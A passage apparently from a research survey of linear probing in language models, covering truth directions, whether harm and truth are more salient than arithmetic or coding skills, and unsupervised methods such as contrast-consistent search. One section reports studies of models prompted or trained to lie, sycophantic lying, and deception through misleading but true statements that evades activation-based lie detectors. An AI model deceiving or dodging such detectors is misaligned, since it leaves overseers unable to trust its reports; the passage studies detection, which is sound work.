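Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that models have both general and specific truth directions. Their main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, events in fiction, and whether conduct is ethical. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on *sycophantic lying*, where the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each.

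Ying and colleagues also object to comparing probes by ordinary cosine similarity. The activations they studied had 8,192 dimensions but varied mostly along fewer than 100. A probe's weights in the other dimensions hardly affect its scores, yet they can make two similar probes look nearly perpendicular. When they weighted each dimension by how much the activations varied along it, similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% without the weighting.

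Azizian and colleagues' low similarities are therefore weak evidence that the tasks have nothing in common. Their transfer failures are harder to dismiss, because a probe's score on a new task doesn't depend on how angles are measured. The two studies are compatible, because a general direction can exist even if training on labels from a few topics doesn't find it. Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on labelled examples of every kind of truth they tested it on, while Azizian and colleagues used none from the target task.

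Probes also transfer less well to harder claims, even when the topic stays the same. Poulis and colleagues used claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two had an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. They found a similar decline on longer arithmetic problems.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from chat models. The main exception is Ying and colleagues' comparison of base and chat versions of Llama. Probes trained on their true and false statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in both the 70B and the 8B base model, but only 0.62 in the 70B chat model and 0.59 in the 8B chat model. Chat training seems to have made the models represent sycophantic answers less like other falsehoods. This is compatible with the stability result from Du and colleagues,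 who tested only factual statements, but their result may not extend to other kinds of truth.

A general direction may also have little influence on what a model writes. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct while it compared correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. Most domain-specific directions slightly raised its preference for the correct answer, while the general direction slightly lowered it. They suspect the general direction was mixed up with sycophancy. If so, the experiment is an imperfect test of that influence.

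### Why predicting text might produce a truth signal

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason why base models might represent truth even though they get no reward for telling it. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so representing truth would help a model predict text. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to later claim that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can then predict the second more accurately.

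Their evidence from real text is thin. In a collection of news articles, annotators had marked 2.1% of event mentions as certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both marked this way about twice as often as expected by chance. But this type of label records whether an article presents an event as having happened. A truthful report that nobody was injured could therefore count as "false", and such denials may cluster for reasons unrelated to honesty.

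The rest of the argument uses an artificial language. Each text has the form x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are their attributes, such as a country and its capital. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts can check whether y is correct, which tells it whether to expect the correct y′. If there are very many possible attributes, this reduces its average prediction error on y′ by

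H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

The saving is 1 bit when half the texts are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. With ρ at 0.99, a one-layer transformer memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and even with so small a saving, a linear probe could separate true from false texts after about 7,500.

In this small model, the truth signal comes from subtracting the attribute in the statement from the one the model predicts for x. If the two match, they largely cancel. If they don't, both remain and make the activation longer. A normalisation step then rescales every activation to the same length. Suppose that one component equals 1 after every statement, and that the squared length is 2 after a true statement and 6 after a false one. Rescaling to length 1 changes this component to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for true statements and 1/√6 ≈ 0.41 for false ones, so a simple threshold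 separates them. The same rescaling makes the model more confident about y′ after a true statement.

Llama 3 8B, trained on ordinary text, was also sensitive to earlier falsehoods. In one comparison, it assigned the correct answer about 4.6 times less probability after false sentences than after true ones. This fits the hypothesis, but a model that only copied the pattern of its prompt would do the same.

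Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Pythia 6.9B, a base model, at successive training checkpoints. At each one, they measured how often the model completed a fact correctly and how well a probe classified the surrounding statements as true or false.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
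| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

The truth signal grew along with the model's knowledge, much more gradually than in the artificial language, where the signal appeared long after memorisation was complete. The OLMo truth probe in the previous section also improved during pretraining. An untrained network should score about 0.5, so the 0.38 at step 0 suggests that small differences between checkpoints mean little.

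Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates the truth signal in Pythia, where the signal built up gradually across many layers. The experiment therefore supports the claim that text prediction can produce a truth signal, but not their account of how a large model computes it.

### Does linear encoding make truth salient?

A linear encoding makes truth decodable, but not necessarily salient. The main truth experiments in base models used plenty of good supervision, so they can't show that little or poor supervision would be enough. Du and colleagues' six sets contain 3,167 statements. The five sets used for training held about 1,700 to 3,000 of these in total, depending on which set was left out, and all the labels were meant to be correct.

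Marks and Tegmark's plots are better evidence of salience. In the larger base models, the difference between true and false statements was visible along the two directions of greatest variance, which they found without using labels. But they had deliberately built each set of statements so that little else varied. When Azizian and colleagues plotted answers from several tasks together, the answers grouped mainly by task and only secondarily by whether they were right. So truth may be prominent among statements about cities but not in ordinary text, where topic, style and language all vary.

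Negation provides a more direct counterexample. At layer 7 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a probe trained on perfectly accurate labels for plain statements could still get negated statements backwards. The labels fit both truth and association, and association was more prominent at that layer. By the middle layers, a probe trained on the same labels worked on both kinds of statement. So truth can be linearly decodable at every layer but more prominent than association only in some.

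### Truth, honesty and common belief

Honesty means saying what one believes, so it depends on the speaker as well as the statement. Someone who sincerely repeats an error, for example, is still honest. A base model continues texts by many different writers, so even a perfect truth probe would not show whether it will go on to write honestly as an assistant.

Ying and colleagues separated truth from honesty by telling a chat model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that only false statements followed the instruction. Probes trained on ordinary statements failed to detect this kind of dishonesty. A probe trained to detect it had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it tended to rank true and false statements in the wrong order.

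*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models could reliably deceive with statements that were misleading but not false. A probe that detects only false statements would miss this kind of deception.

Training models to lie also makes their lies harder to detect. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open models prompted to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. But every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. A detector that read the models' written reasoning still reached 82% balanced accuracy, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the models' beliefs.

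The hardest alternative to rule out in base models is that truth probes detect common belief rather than truth. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their uncontroversial statements can't separate "true" from "commonly believed". Ravfogel and colleagues' theory doesn't separate them either, because in their artificial language the true attribute is the one that most often follows the subject in training. By the same mechanism, a base model trained on many pages claiming that bats are blind could encode that claim as true.

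This matters most when the labels are weak. Suppose a labeller marks 1,000 statements as true or false and gets 100 wrong, all because those statements are popular myths. A probe for common belief would match all 1,000 labels, while a probe for truth would match only 900. Training would produce the truth probe only if truth were prominent enough in the activations to make up for the worse fit. We can't test this with simple statements about cities or chemical symbols, because what people believe about them is nearly always true.

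## Side-by-side comparisons with arithmetic, coding and factual skills

Testing whether harm and truth are more salient than skills requires probing for the skills too. A few studies have probed several concepts at once, and many more have looked for arithmetic, correct code or a model's own mistakes, mostly in chat models.

### Several concepts in one base model

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct comparison in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* They trained difference-in-means probes for four concepts in two small base models. Each concept had 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples, and they kept a fifth of these for testing. The toxicity examples were rude sentences and polite rewrites of them, the truth examples came from three of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, and the sentiment examples were film reviews. The "reasoning" probe had to separate questions that require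 linking several facts from questions that require only one.

| Concept | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 90.0% | 90.9% |
| Truthfulness | 88.2% | 55.2% |
| Reasoning | 87.6% | 76.5% |
| Sentiment | 80.1% | 63.0% |

Guessing would score 50%. Palit and colleagues chose the layer where the average score of positive examples rose most steeply, so some probes would do a little better at another layer.

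In Gemma, toxicity, truthfulness and reasoning score within 2.4 points of each other. In Llama, toxicity is far ahead, but truthfulness comes last and is barely above chance. These results don't support ranking safety traits as a group first. They are also weak evidence about skills, because the reasoning probe detects what kind of question a text contains, not whether the model can answer it. The probe may partly detect the question's format, since one feature that appeared for 71 reasoning prompts and no recall prompts responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual".

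The same study reports a rank correlation that peaks at 0.86 for toxicity and 0.66 for truthfulness, with weak results for sentiment and reasoning. It's tempting to read this as a ranking by salience, but it measures something else. Palit and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, networks that approximate the computation in a model's layers with a large dictionary of features. For each of 100 prompts per concept, they recorded which of 100 highly active features were present. A linear regression then used this list of ones and zeros to predict the probe's margin on prompts it had not seen:

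margin = θᵀx − τ,

where θᵀx is the probe's score and τ is the midpoint between the average scores of the two classes. The correlation compares the order of the prompts by predicted margin with their order by actual margin. It is 1 if the orders match and 0 if they are unrelated.

A correlation of 0.86 therefore means that the presence or absence of individual features predicts the toxicity probe's score well. It doesn't mean that the probe is more accurate or that toxicity accounts for more of the variance in the activations. The reasoning probe was 87.6% accurate, yet the regression never explained more than 14% of the variance in that probe's margin.

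Toxicity clearly leads on this measure, since its correlation at every layer was above 0.66, the peak for truthfulness. But two features in the first layer accounted for most of the signal. According to Palit and colleagues, one responds to insults about mental ability and the other to swear words and slurs. A polite rewrite keeps the topic of a sentence but removes such words, so a list of rude words would probably separate the two versions well. The high correlation may therefore show that toxicity is easy to detect from vocabulary.

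The model's next word also didn't seem to depend on the toxicity signal. When Palit and colleagues removed the features that contributed only to the toxicity probe, the average score in Gemma fell from 102.5 to 41.3, but the most likely next token never changed. Doing the same for truthfulness lowered the score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next token for 25% of prompts. On this evidence, the truth signal is harder to trace to single features but overlaps more with the computation that produces text.

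Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, followed five concepts through 360 pretraining checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter base model. At each checkpoint, they trained a linear probe for each concept on each of 32 layers. The datasets were TruthfulQA, ToxiGen, a privacy test, a stereotype test, and film reviews with the case of 5% of the letters changed. For all five concepts, probe accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated, and it was highest in the middle layers.

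This could mean that safety concepts form early, but Qian and colleagues did not include arithmetic or code, which might form just as early. The altered film reviews followed the same pattern, even though detecting odd capital letters has little to do with safety.

Qian and colleagues also steered the chat version with a truth direction taken from the model halfway through pretraining. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 39% to 73%, compared with 70% using the chat model's own direction. Scores on a maths test fell from 25.9% to 24.2%. This is further evidence that a usable truth direction exists before chat training, but it doesn't compare truth with mathematics, because the researchers didn't try to improve the maths scores in the same way.

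### Arithmetic

Evidence about arithmetic comes mostly from a chat model. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave the chat version of Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers, such as 327 + 471, and recorded its activations at the equals sign. They used 800 sums, half of which the model got wrong, and trained probes on 560 of them. In the last layers, the probes identified the first digit of the answer the model was about to give with about 92% accuracy, and the first digit of the correct answer with more than 90%.

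Even if the second kind of probe made all its mistakes on sums that the model got wrong, it would still be right on at least 80% of those sums. So the activations often contain information about the correct digit when the model is about to write a wrong one.

To test whether the probe does the addition itself, Sun and colleagues trained small neural-network probes to read the digits of the two input numbers at layer 5. These probes were 88 to 100% accurate, so a probe that could add should have found the right answer at that layer too. Probes found it reliably only in much deeper layers, which suggests that the model does most of the computation. But Sun and colleagues think it more likely that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the right answer than that they read a clean copy of it from the model.

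Comparing the two decoded digits gives an error detector. The best detectors were 90 to 95% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. All of them were near chance in early layers, whereas the harm probes of Wang and colleagues reached 94 to 98% on the first layer of chat models. This is good evidence that the arithmetic probes depend on the model's computation, while much of a harm probe's score can come from the words themselves.

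The type of probe mattered a great deal. A linear regression that tried to place the digits along one line failed at every layer. A circular probe did well. It projects the activation x onto two directions w₁ and w₂, takes the angle

θ = atan2(w₁ᵀx, w₂ᵀx),

and converts it to a digit by multiplying by 10/2π. On a circle, 9 is next to 0, and no single direction puts all ten digits in order. An experimenter who looked for both harm and digits along a single direction could therefore conclude that harm is more salient when the digits are merely arranged differently. A logistic regression with a separate direction for each digit also worked, so the information was not hard to reach with a suitable probe.

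Without retraining, the error detectors were also more than 80% accurate on word problems that the model solved step by step. So, at least in this chat model, correctness in addition can be decoded with a few hundred labels, and the detectors generalise somewhat.

### Will the model answer correctly?

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's activations before it starts answering predict whether its answer will be right. They recorded activations at the end of each question and took the difference between the mean activations for trivia questions the model went on to answer correctly and for those it got wrong. They then tested this direction on questions about other subjects. Five of their six models are chat or reasoning models. The sixth, Llama 3.1 8B, is probably the base model, because it lacks the "Instruct" label that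 marks the chat models.

As a control, they trained classifiers on embeddings of the question text from a separate OpenAI model. These classifiers know what a question is about but have no access to the activations of the model under test. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROCs were:

| Questions | Direction from trivia | Text control from trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.804 | 0.852 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.722 | 0.630 |
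| Countries of cities | 0.732 | 0.663 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.680 | 0.623 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.858 | 0.528 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.534 | 0.558 |

On trivia, the control beat the probe. The control used logistic regression, which is more flexible than the probe's difference in means, so this doesn't prove that the activations held less information. On the other factual subjects, the probe beat the control by 0.06 to 0.09.

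The direction learned from trivia did even better on simple sums than on trivia, but the control for the sums is weak. It was trained only on trivia questions, so it couldn't learn that sums with longer numbers are harder. A classifier based on digit count might do well, so the margin of 0.33 probably overstates what the activations add.

The trivia direction failed on GSM8K in all six models. Directions trained on GSM8K itself classified 65 to 67% of its questions correctly, against about 50% for the trivia direction, so the models' activations did hold some information about success on these problems. The best result in the table was on bare sums and the worst was on arithmetic word problems, so any comparison of harm with arithmetic has to specify which kind it uses.

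The rows for cities and birth years are about factual attributes, but they show whether the model will get the place or date right, not whether a probe can read the place or date from the activations.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also varied the number of labels, all of which were for trivia questions. About 160 questions gave robust results, and 2,560 matched the full set of 48,540. Performance on simple arithmetic took the most labels to level off, which shows how quickly a trivia direction becomes useful for sums. The experiment did not test how many labelled sums a probe would need, so it is not good evidence that skills need more supervision than safety traits.

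### Correct code

Code correctness is well suited to probing because tests can supply the labels. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave 444 programming tasks to a chat model, Qwen3 4B, and recorded its activations before it wrote anything. A probe trained on about 355 of the tasks predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass, with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657. After Di Cicco removed the part of each activation that length could predict linearly, the probe still reached 0.842.

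Length is only one sign that a task is hard, however, so the probe could still be recognising difficult topics rather than anything about the program. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, found evidence for this in two larger chat models, which judged programs they had already written. Predictors of correctness carried over from one set of tasks to another largely by identifying problems on which the model tends to fail. They were much worse at ranking several programs written for the same problem.

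A pooled score can be misleading because a predictor can do well by separating easy problems from hard ones, without using any information about the code. Suppose half the problems are easy and 90% of programs for them pass, while the other half are hard and 10% pass. A predictor based only on difficulty gives every program for an easy problem the same high score and every program for a hard problem the same low score. A random passing program then outranks a random failing one 81% of the time and ties with it 18% of the time. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.90.

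Comparing programs for the same task avoids this problem. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, used directions in four chat models to pick the one correct program out of four, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had reached 41 to 63% accuracy. The new study tried 576 combinations of model, data and method. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, the best method was right 71 to 77% of the time. It used the plain difference in means and averaged activations over the whole program.

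The same method did much worse with directions from other data. Directions from a different set of Python tasks scored 36 to 41% on BigCodeBench in Mistral, CodeLlama and OpenCoder, and directions from artificial tasks scored 16 to 28%, near or below chance.

Part of the high score may reflect who wrote each program rather than whether it was correct. In the pairs used to find the direction, the correct program was the benchmark's own solution and the incorrect one came from a language model. The direction could therefore separate the programs by author, as could happen with the questions by GPT-4 and Claude in Zhou and colleagues' study.

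Ribeiro and colleagues tried to remove such cues by pairing correct programs with slightly changed versions that failed the tests, such as one with a + b replaced by a − b. On BigCodeBench, a direction fitted to these pairs separated new pairs of the same kind with high accuracy. It did not carry over to choosing among the benchmark's ordinary programs, so removing a shortcut cue from the training data did not produce a general correctness probe.

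### The results in one table

The table below lists the main figures. The last column gives the only valid comparison for each row, or marks the row as not comparable with any other.

| What the probe predicts | Source and model | Type | Training labels | Score | Chance | Control | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic or polite sentence | Palit and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | Base | 8,000 | 90.0% accuracy | 50% | Same topic in both classes | Only with the other Gemma base rows |
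| True or false statement | Same | Base | 8,000 | 88.2% accuracy | 50% | None reported | Only with the other Gemma base rows |
| Several facts or one needed | Same | Base | 8,000 | 87.6% accuracy | 50% | Both classes are trivia questions | Only with the other Gemma base rows |
| Unsafe or safe prompt with similar alarming words | Tsatsos, four models | Base | 375–400 | AUROC 0.15–0.20 above control | 0.5 | Text-only classifier | **No** |
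| Coming trivia answer is right | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Probably base | 48,540 | AUROC 0.804 | 0.5 | Text embeddings, 0.852 | Only with the next row |
| Coming answer to a simple sum is right | Same | Probably base | 48,540, all trivia | AUROC 0.858 | 0.5 | Text embeddings, 0.528 | Only with the previous row |
| Model's sum is wrong | Sun and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | Chat | 560 | 90–95% accuracy | 50% | Early layers, near chance | **No** |
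| Coming program will pass | Di Cicco, Qwen3 4B | Chat | About 355 | AUROC 0.881 | 0.5 | Prompt length, 0.657 | **No** |
| Correct program out of four | Ribeiro and colleagues, four models | Chat | About 110 pairs | 71–77% accuracy | 25% | All four are for the same task | **No** |

The table's comparisons are imperfect because the datasets differ in difficulty and in how many shortcut cues they contain. No row compares refusal with a skill in a base model, so the table provides no evidence on whether refusal is more salient than task capabilities.

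The label counts in the table weaken one argument for the special salience of safety traits, because on present evidence, needing few labels is not unique to harm or truth. A harm probe works after 100 examples, but a few hundred labels were also enough to detect errors in addition and to predict whether code would be correct before it was written. The skill results come from chat models, however, and further training may have made correctness easier to read.

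### Judging an answer and producing one

If a probe can detect whether a sum is right, the model has some information about correctness, but it may not be able to do the sum. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), a probe trained to find the right option was more accurate than the models' own answers across both model families and all benchmarks. Another probe could predict the model's own choice, often with over 90% accuracy, so the activations contained both the right answer and the one the model would give. Part of the first probe's advantage may come from the labelled examples it had for each benchmark.

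Steering experiments confirm that a probe can detect success at a task even when its direction can't reliably improve performance. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied six diffusion models, which write code by repeatedly filling in a partly masked text. Probes could distinguish passing programs from failing ones in all six. Adding a direction from such a probe did not reliably improve the code, although subtracting it made the code worse.

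Probes are a fair test of the salience claim if "eliciting a skill" means getting the model to judge code, but if it means getting the model to write good code, we need experiments that train the model and measure what it produces. Judging and producing are closer for safety traits, because a judgement is often all we want from a model that recognises harm.

Judging whether a sum is correct also means judging whether a statement is true, so a truth probe's score on sums depends on how well the model can add. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) provides a rough illustration using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A truth probe had an AUROC of 0.84 for anatomy, where the model answered 68% of questions correctly, and 0.61 for abstract algebra, where it answered 34% correctly. Two subjects can't establish a trend, but they show that the score can vary a lot between subjects even when the concept, model and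 type of probe stay the same.

It makes little sense to ask whether truth is more salient than arithmetic without fixing the subject of the statements. We could ask instead whether a truth probe needs fewer labels for statements about cities than for statements about sums, if the model is equally accurate on both. Since the probe would detect truth in both cases, this would compare factual recall with calculation.

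### An invented comparison

Suppose a harm probe is 98% accurate and a word-count classifier is 93% accurate on the same texts, while an arithmetic probe is 80% accurate and a word-count classifier is 50% accurate on the same sums. The harm probe scores higher, but using activations instead of word counts improves accuracy by only 5 points for harm, compared with 30 points for arithmetic.

Arithmetic's larger gain in points doesn't settle the comparison, because the harm probe could have gained at most 7 points. It gained 5 of those 7, or 71%, while the arithmetic probe gained 30 of a possible 50, or 60%. Harm is therefore higher on raw accuracy and on the share of possible gain, and arithmetic is higher on points gained. Each measure is reasonable, so the problem is the harm dataset, which leaves too little for the model to add.

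The remedy is to choose harmful and harmless texts that a word count can't tell apart. Suppose that both controls now score 50%, and that the experimenter trains each probe on different numbers of labels:

| Labels | Harm probe | Arithmetic probe |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 66% | 52% |
| 64 | 69% | 58% |
| 256 | 70% | 70% |
| 1,024 | 70% | 80% |

With 1,024 labels, the arithmetic probe is clearly more accurate. But the harm probe reaches most of its final accuracy with 16 labels, while the arithmetic probe needs between 64 and 256 to get halfway from 50% to its final score. If a concept is salient when a probe needs few labels to learn it, harm is more salient than arithmetic here. Nearly all the experiments in the large table above used only one training size, so they could not show this difference.

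### How to run a fair test

A fair experiment would need to deal with all of these problems at once:

- The models should be base models with known pretraining data, preferably from several families and in several sizes. The results from Palit and colleagues show why, since truthfulness was near the top in one small model and at the bottom in the other.

- Every task should be a yes-or-no judgement about a pair of closely matched texts. For harm, the XSTest questions about killing a Python process and killing a person are a good model. Sums can differ in one digit of the answer, and programs in one operator. For refusal, the pairs could be replies such as "I can't recommend it" and "I can't recommend it enough".

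- Each concept needs many datasets. With one dataset per concept, the experiment would compare two datasets, and any difference in their quality would look like a difference in salience.

- The same text-only classifier and the same probe on an untrained network should accompany every probe, with the same number of labels. Tsatsos's harm study had a text-only control and Maruyama and Pace's had an untrained network, but a comparison with skills needs both.

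- The experimenter should train on 4, 8, 16 and so on up to at least 1,024 labels, draw each training set many times, and plot accuracy above the control against the number of labels. Choosing the layer must use only those labels, since picking it with thousands of extra ones would bring in the supervision that the test is meant to limit.

- A circular or neural-network probe should run alongside the linear one, with random labels as a check on memorising. Otherwise concepts that happen to lie along one direction have an unfair advantage.

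Difficulty is harder to control. Matching tasks by the base model's accuracy could remove the difference we want to measure, because a model may answer questions about a concept accurately because that concept is salient. Human error rates and response times don't depend on the model, but some tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, such as multiplying long numbers. Reporting the result with each kind of matching would at least show whether the ranking depends on the choice.

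The claim would have real support if harmfulness, refusal and truthfulness reached most of their final margin with fewer labels than arithmetic and coding did, across most models and datasets. If the two groups' curves overlapped, the safety traits might still be easy to elicit, but there would be no reason to call them more salient than skills.

No published study appears to have run this full comparison. The closest template is *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), who tested whether sparse autoencoders improve probes. They probed two base models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 113 yes-or-no tasks. The tasks include factual attributes, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or a place is in Manhattan, as well as the emotion in a tweet and whether one sentence follows from another. They trained probes on 20 training set sizes, from 2 to 1,024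 examples, and in a separate experiment randomly flipped up to 50% of the labels.

Their main results average over the tasks, because they were comparing types of probe. They did not group the tasks into safety traits and skills, match them for difficulty or subtract a text-only control. Their code is public, so another team could add matched pairs for harm, refusal, truth, arithmetic and coding, then use the same procedure. Randomly flipping labels would be only a first step towards testing poor supervision, because human errors tend to follow a pattern. The labeller in the first section, for example, judged difficult texts by their length.

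## What stands out when no labels are given

A search without labels is the most direct test of salience, because it can only return whatever is most prominent in the activations, whether or not the experimenter wants it. A probe trained with labels can find even a faint concept, because the labels specify which texts to separate.

### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known search of this kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS turns each yes-or-no question into a *contrast pair*, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text in each pair is true, but CCS uses no labels showing which. It records the activation at the last token of each text, then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No", so that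 the answer word alone no longer separates the two groups.

Next, CCS trains a linear probe that converts each activation to a number between 0 and 1. Let p⁺ be the number for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the number for the "No" text. If these are probabilities of being true, they should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0. The probe minimises the average over all pairs of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

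The first term rewards consistency and the second rewards confidence. Four invented cases show how they work:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The probe's final score for "yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the first row. The last row has the same loss but a score of 0.15, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both readings and reported the better one, so the reported accuracy can't fall below 50%.

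They tested six models on ten datasets. The table compares CCS with asking the model directly and with a probe trained on correct labels:

| Model | Asking the model | CCS | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
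| Mean without T0 | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The mean leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. GPT-J is the only ordinary next-token base model in the table. On GPT-J, CCS was more accurate than direct questions but 16 points less accurate than the labelled probe, so it missed much of what was decodable.

Accuracy also varied between datasets. With DeBERTa, CCS averaged 78.5% but reached about 94% on Amazon reviews. Four of the ten datasets test sentiment or topic classification, so the "true" member of a pair is often just the one with the right label for a review or an article, which is much easier to identify than the truth of a disputed factual claim.

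Burns and colleagues argue that truth is salient, citing the success of methods simpler than CCS as evidence. One such method, which uses the direction of greatest variance among the differences between paired activations, had an average accuracy of 70.1%, nearly as high as that of CCS. CCS also sometimes did well with very few pairs, occasionally just one, although this varied a lot between datasets.

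However, the pairs themselves do much of the work. Suppose an activation is the sum of a topic component t, a style component s and a truth component that is +v for the true text and −v for the false one. The difference within a pair is then

(t + s + v) − (t + s − v) = 2v.

Comparing the two texts in a contrast pair cancels the topic and style they share, however large those effects are. It would also remove nearly all of the variation in text length that hid the concept in the first section's invented example. These results therefore show that truth is prominent among the differences between paired texts, which is much weaker evidence than showing that truth is prominent in a base model's activations on ordinary text.

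### Any feature can satisfy the loss

Burns and colleagues hoped that few features other than truth would satisfy the consistency conditions. Farquhar and colleagues proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions does. Let h be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise, and take a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its loss is

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0.

This probe achieves the lowest possible loss even though it sorts questions by letter count. A second theorem covers probes that output probabilities between 0 and 1. It shows that, under a symmetric version of the loss, reversing a probe's answers on any chosen set of questions leaves the loss unchanged.

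The proofs leave open whether training would find such a probe and whether the probe could be linear. But they show that the loss alone gives no reason to expect a trained probe to track truth, so what it tracks must depend on which features are prominent. Farquhar and colleagues therefore inserted competing features and checked what the methods found. Their main examples used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model.

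In the experiment with "Banana" and "Shed", accuracy on the film reviews' sentiment fell to 50%. Clustering and the direction of greatest variance instead sorted the prompts by which of the two words they contained. CCS's results varied with its random starting point, and a substantial number of its 50 runs identified the word perfectly. A probe trained with labels still worked well, so sentiment remained decodable even though it was no longer the most prominent feature.

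The stray word occurs in both texts of a pair, so a component that tracked only the presence of "Banana" would cancel out. The methods must have found a component that depends on the stray word and the answer together, and it was larger than the one for sentiment.

A more realistic version added a randomly chosen opinion from a character named Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe could simply be checking whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", occurs twice, so the methods may not have found a representation of what Alice believes.

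Another experiment avoided this problem by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. In the examples, Alice answered questions about topics correctly, except those about companies, which she answered wrongly because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given. The simpler methods mostly gave the right answer, so this is weaker evidence of a general failure.

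Even ordinary changes of wording affected the results. On TruthfulQA, an instruction to interpret questions literally made the unsupervised methods more accurate. They should not need this instruction if they had found the model's knowledge.

Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency conditions to have the same problem. Representing what different people believe would help a model predict text by many writers, and each person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. To reduce the influence of a distracting feature, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar activations and normalises each group separately. A later test with a different distraction found no appreciable gain from this method.

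*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) also applied CCS to harm, using matched harmful and harmless statements such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". Across 16 models, CCS separated the two kinds more accurately in larger models and more consistently in instruction-tuned ones. But the harmful statements are also false or widely rejected, so the method may have found truth or social approval instead of harm. The matched pairs also remove most competing features, as in the original experiments.

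### Labels that predict one another

*Internal coherence maximisation* (ICM) tries to make the search more specific. Wen and colleagues use a base model to find a set of labels that fit together. The score for a labelled dataset D is

U(D) = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I(D).

P is the probability the base model assigns to label yᵢ for text xᵢ, given the other examples and their labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled correct, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

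Consider four statements: "honesty is more harmless than lying", "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", and the reverse of each. Suppose that when the labels follow the model's concept of harmlessness, the model gives each label 90% probability based on the other three. With α at 50, the score is 50 × 4 × ln 0.9, or about −21. If the model gave each label only 50% probability, the score would be about −139.

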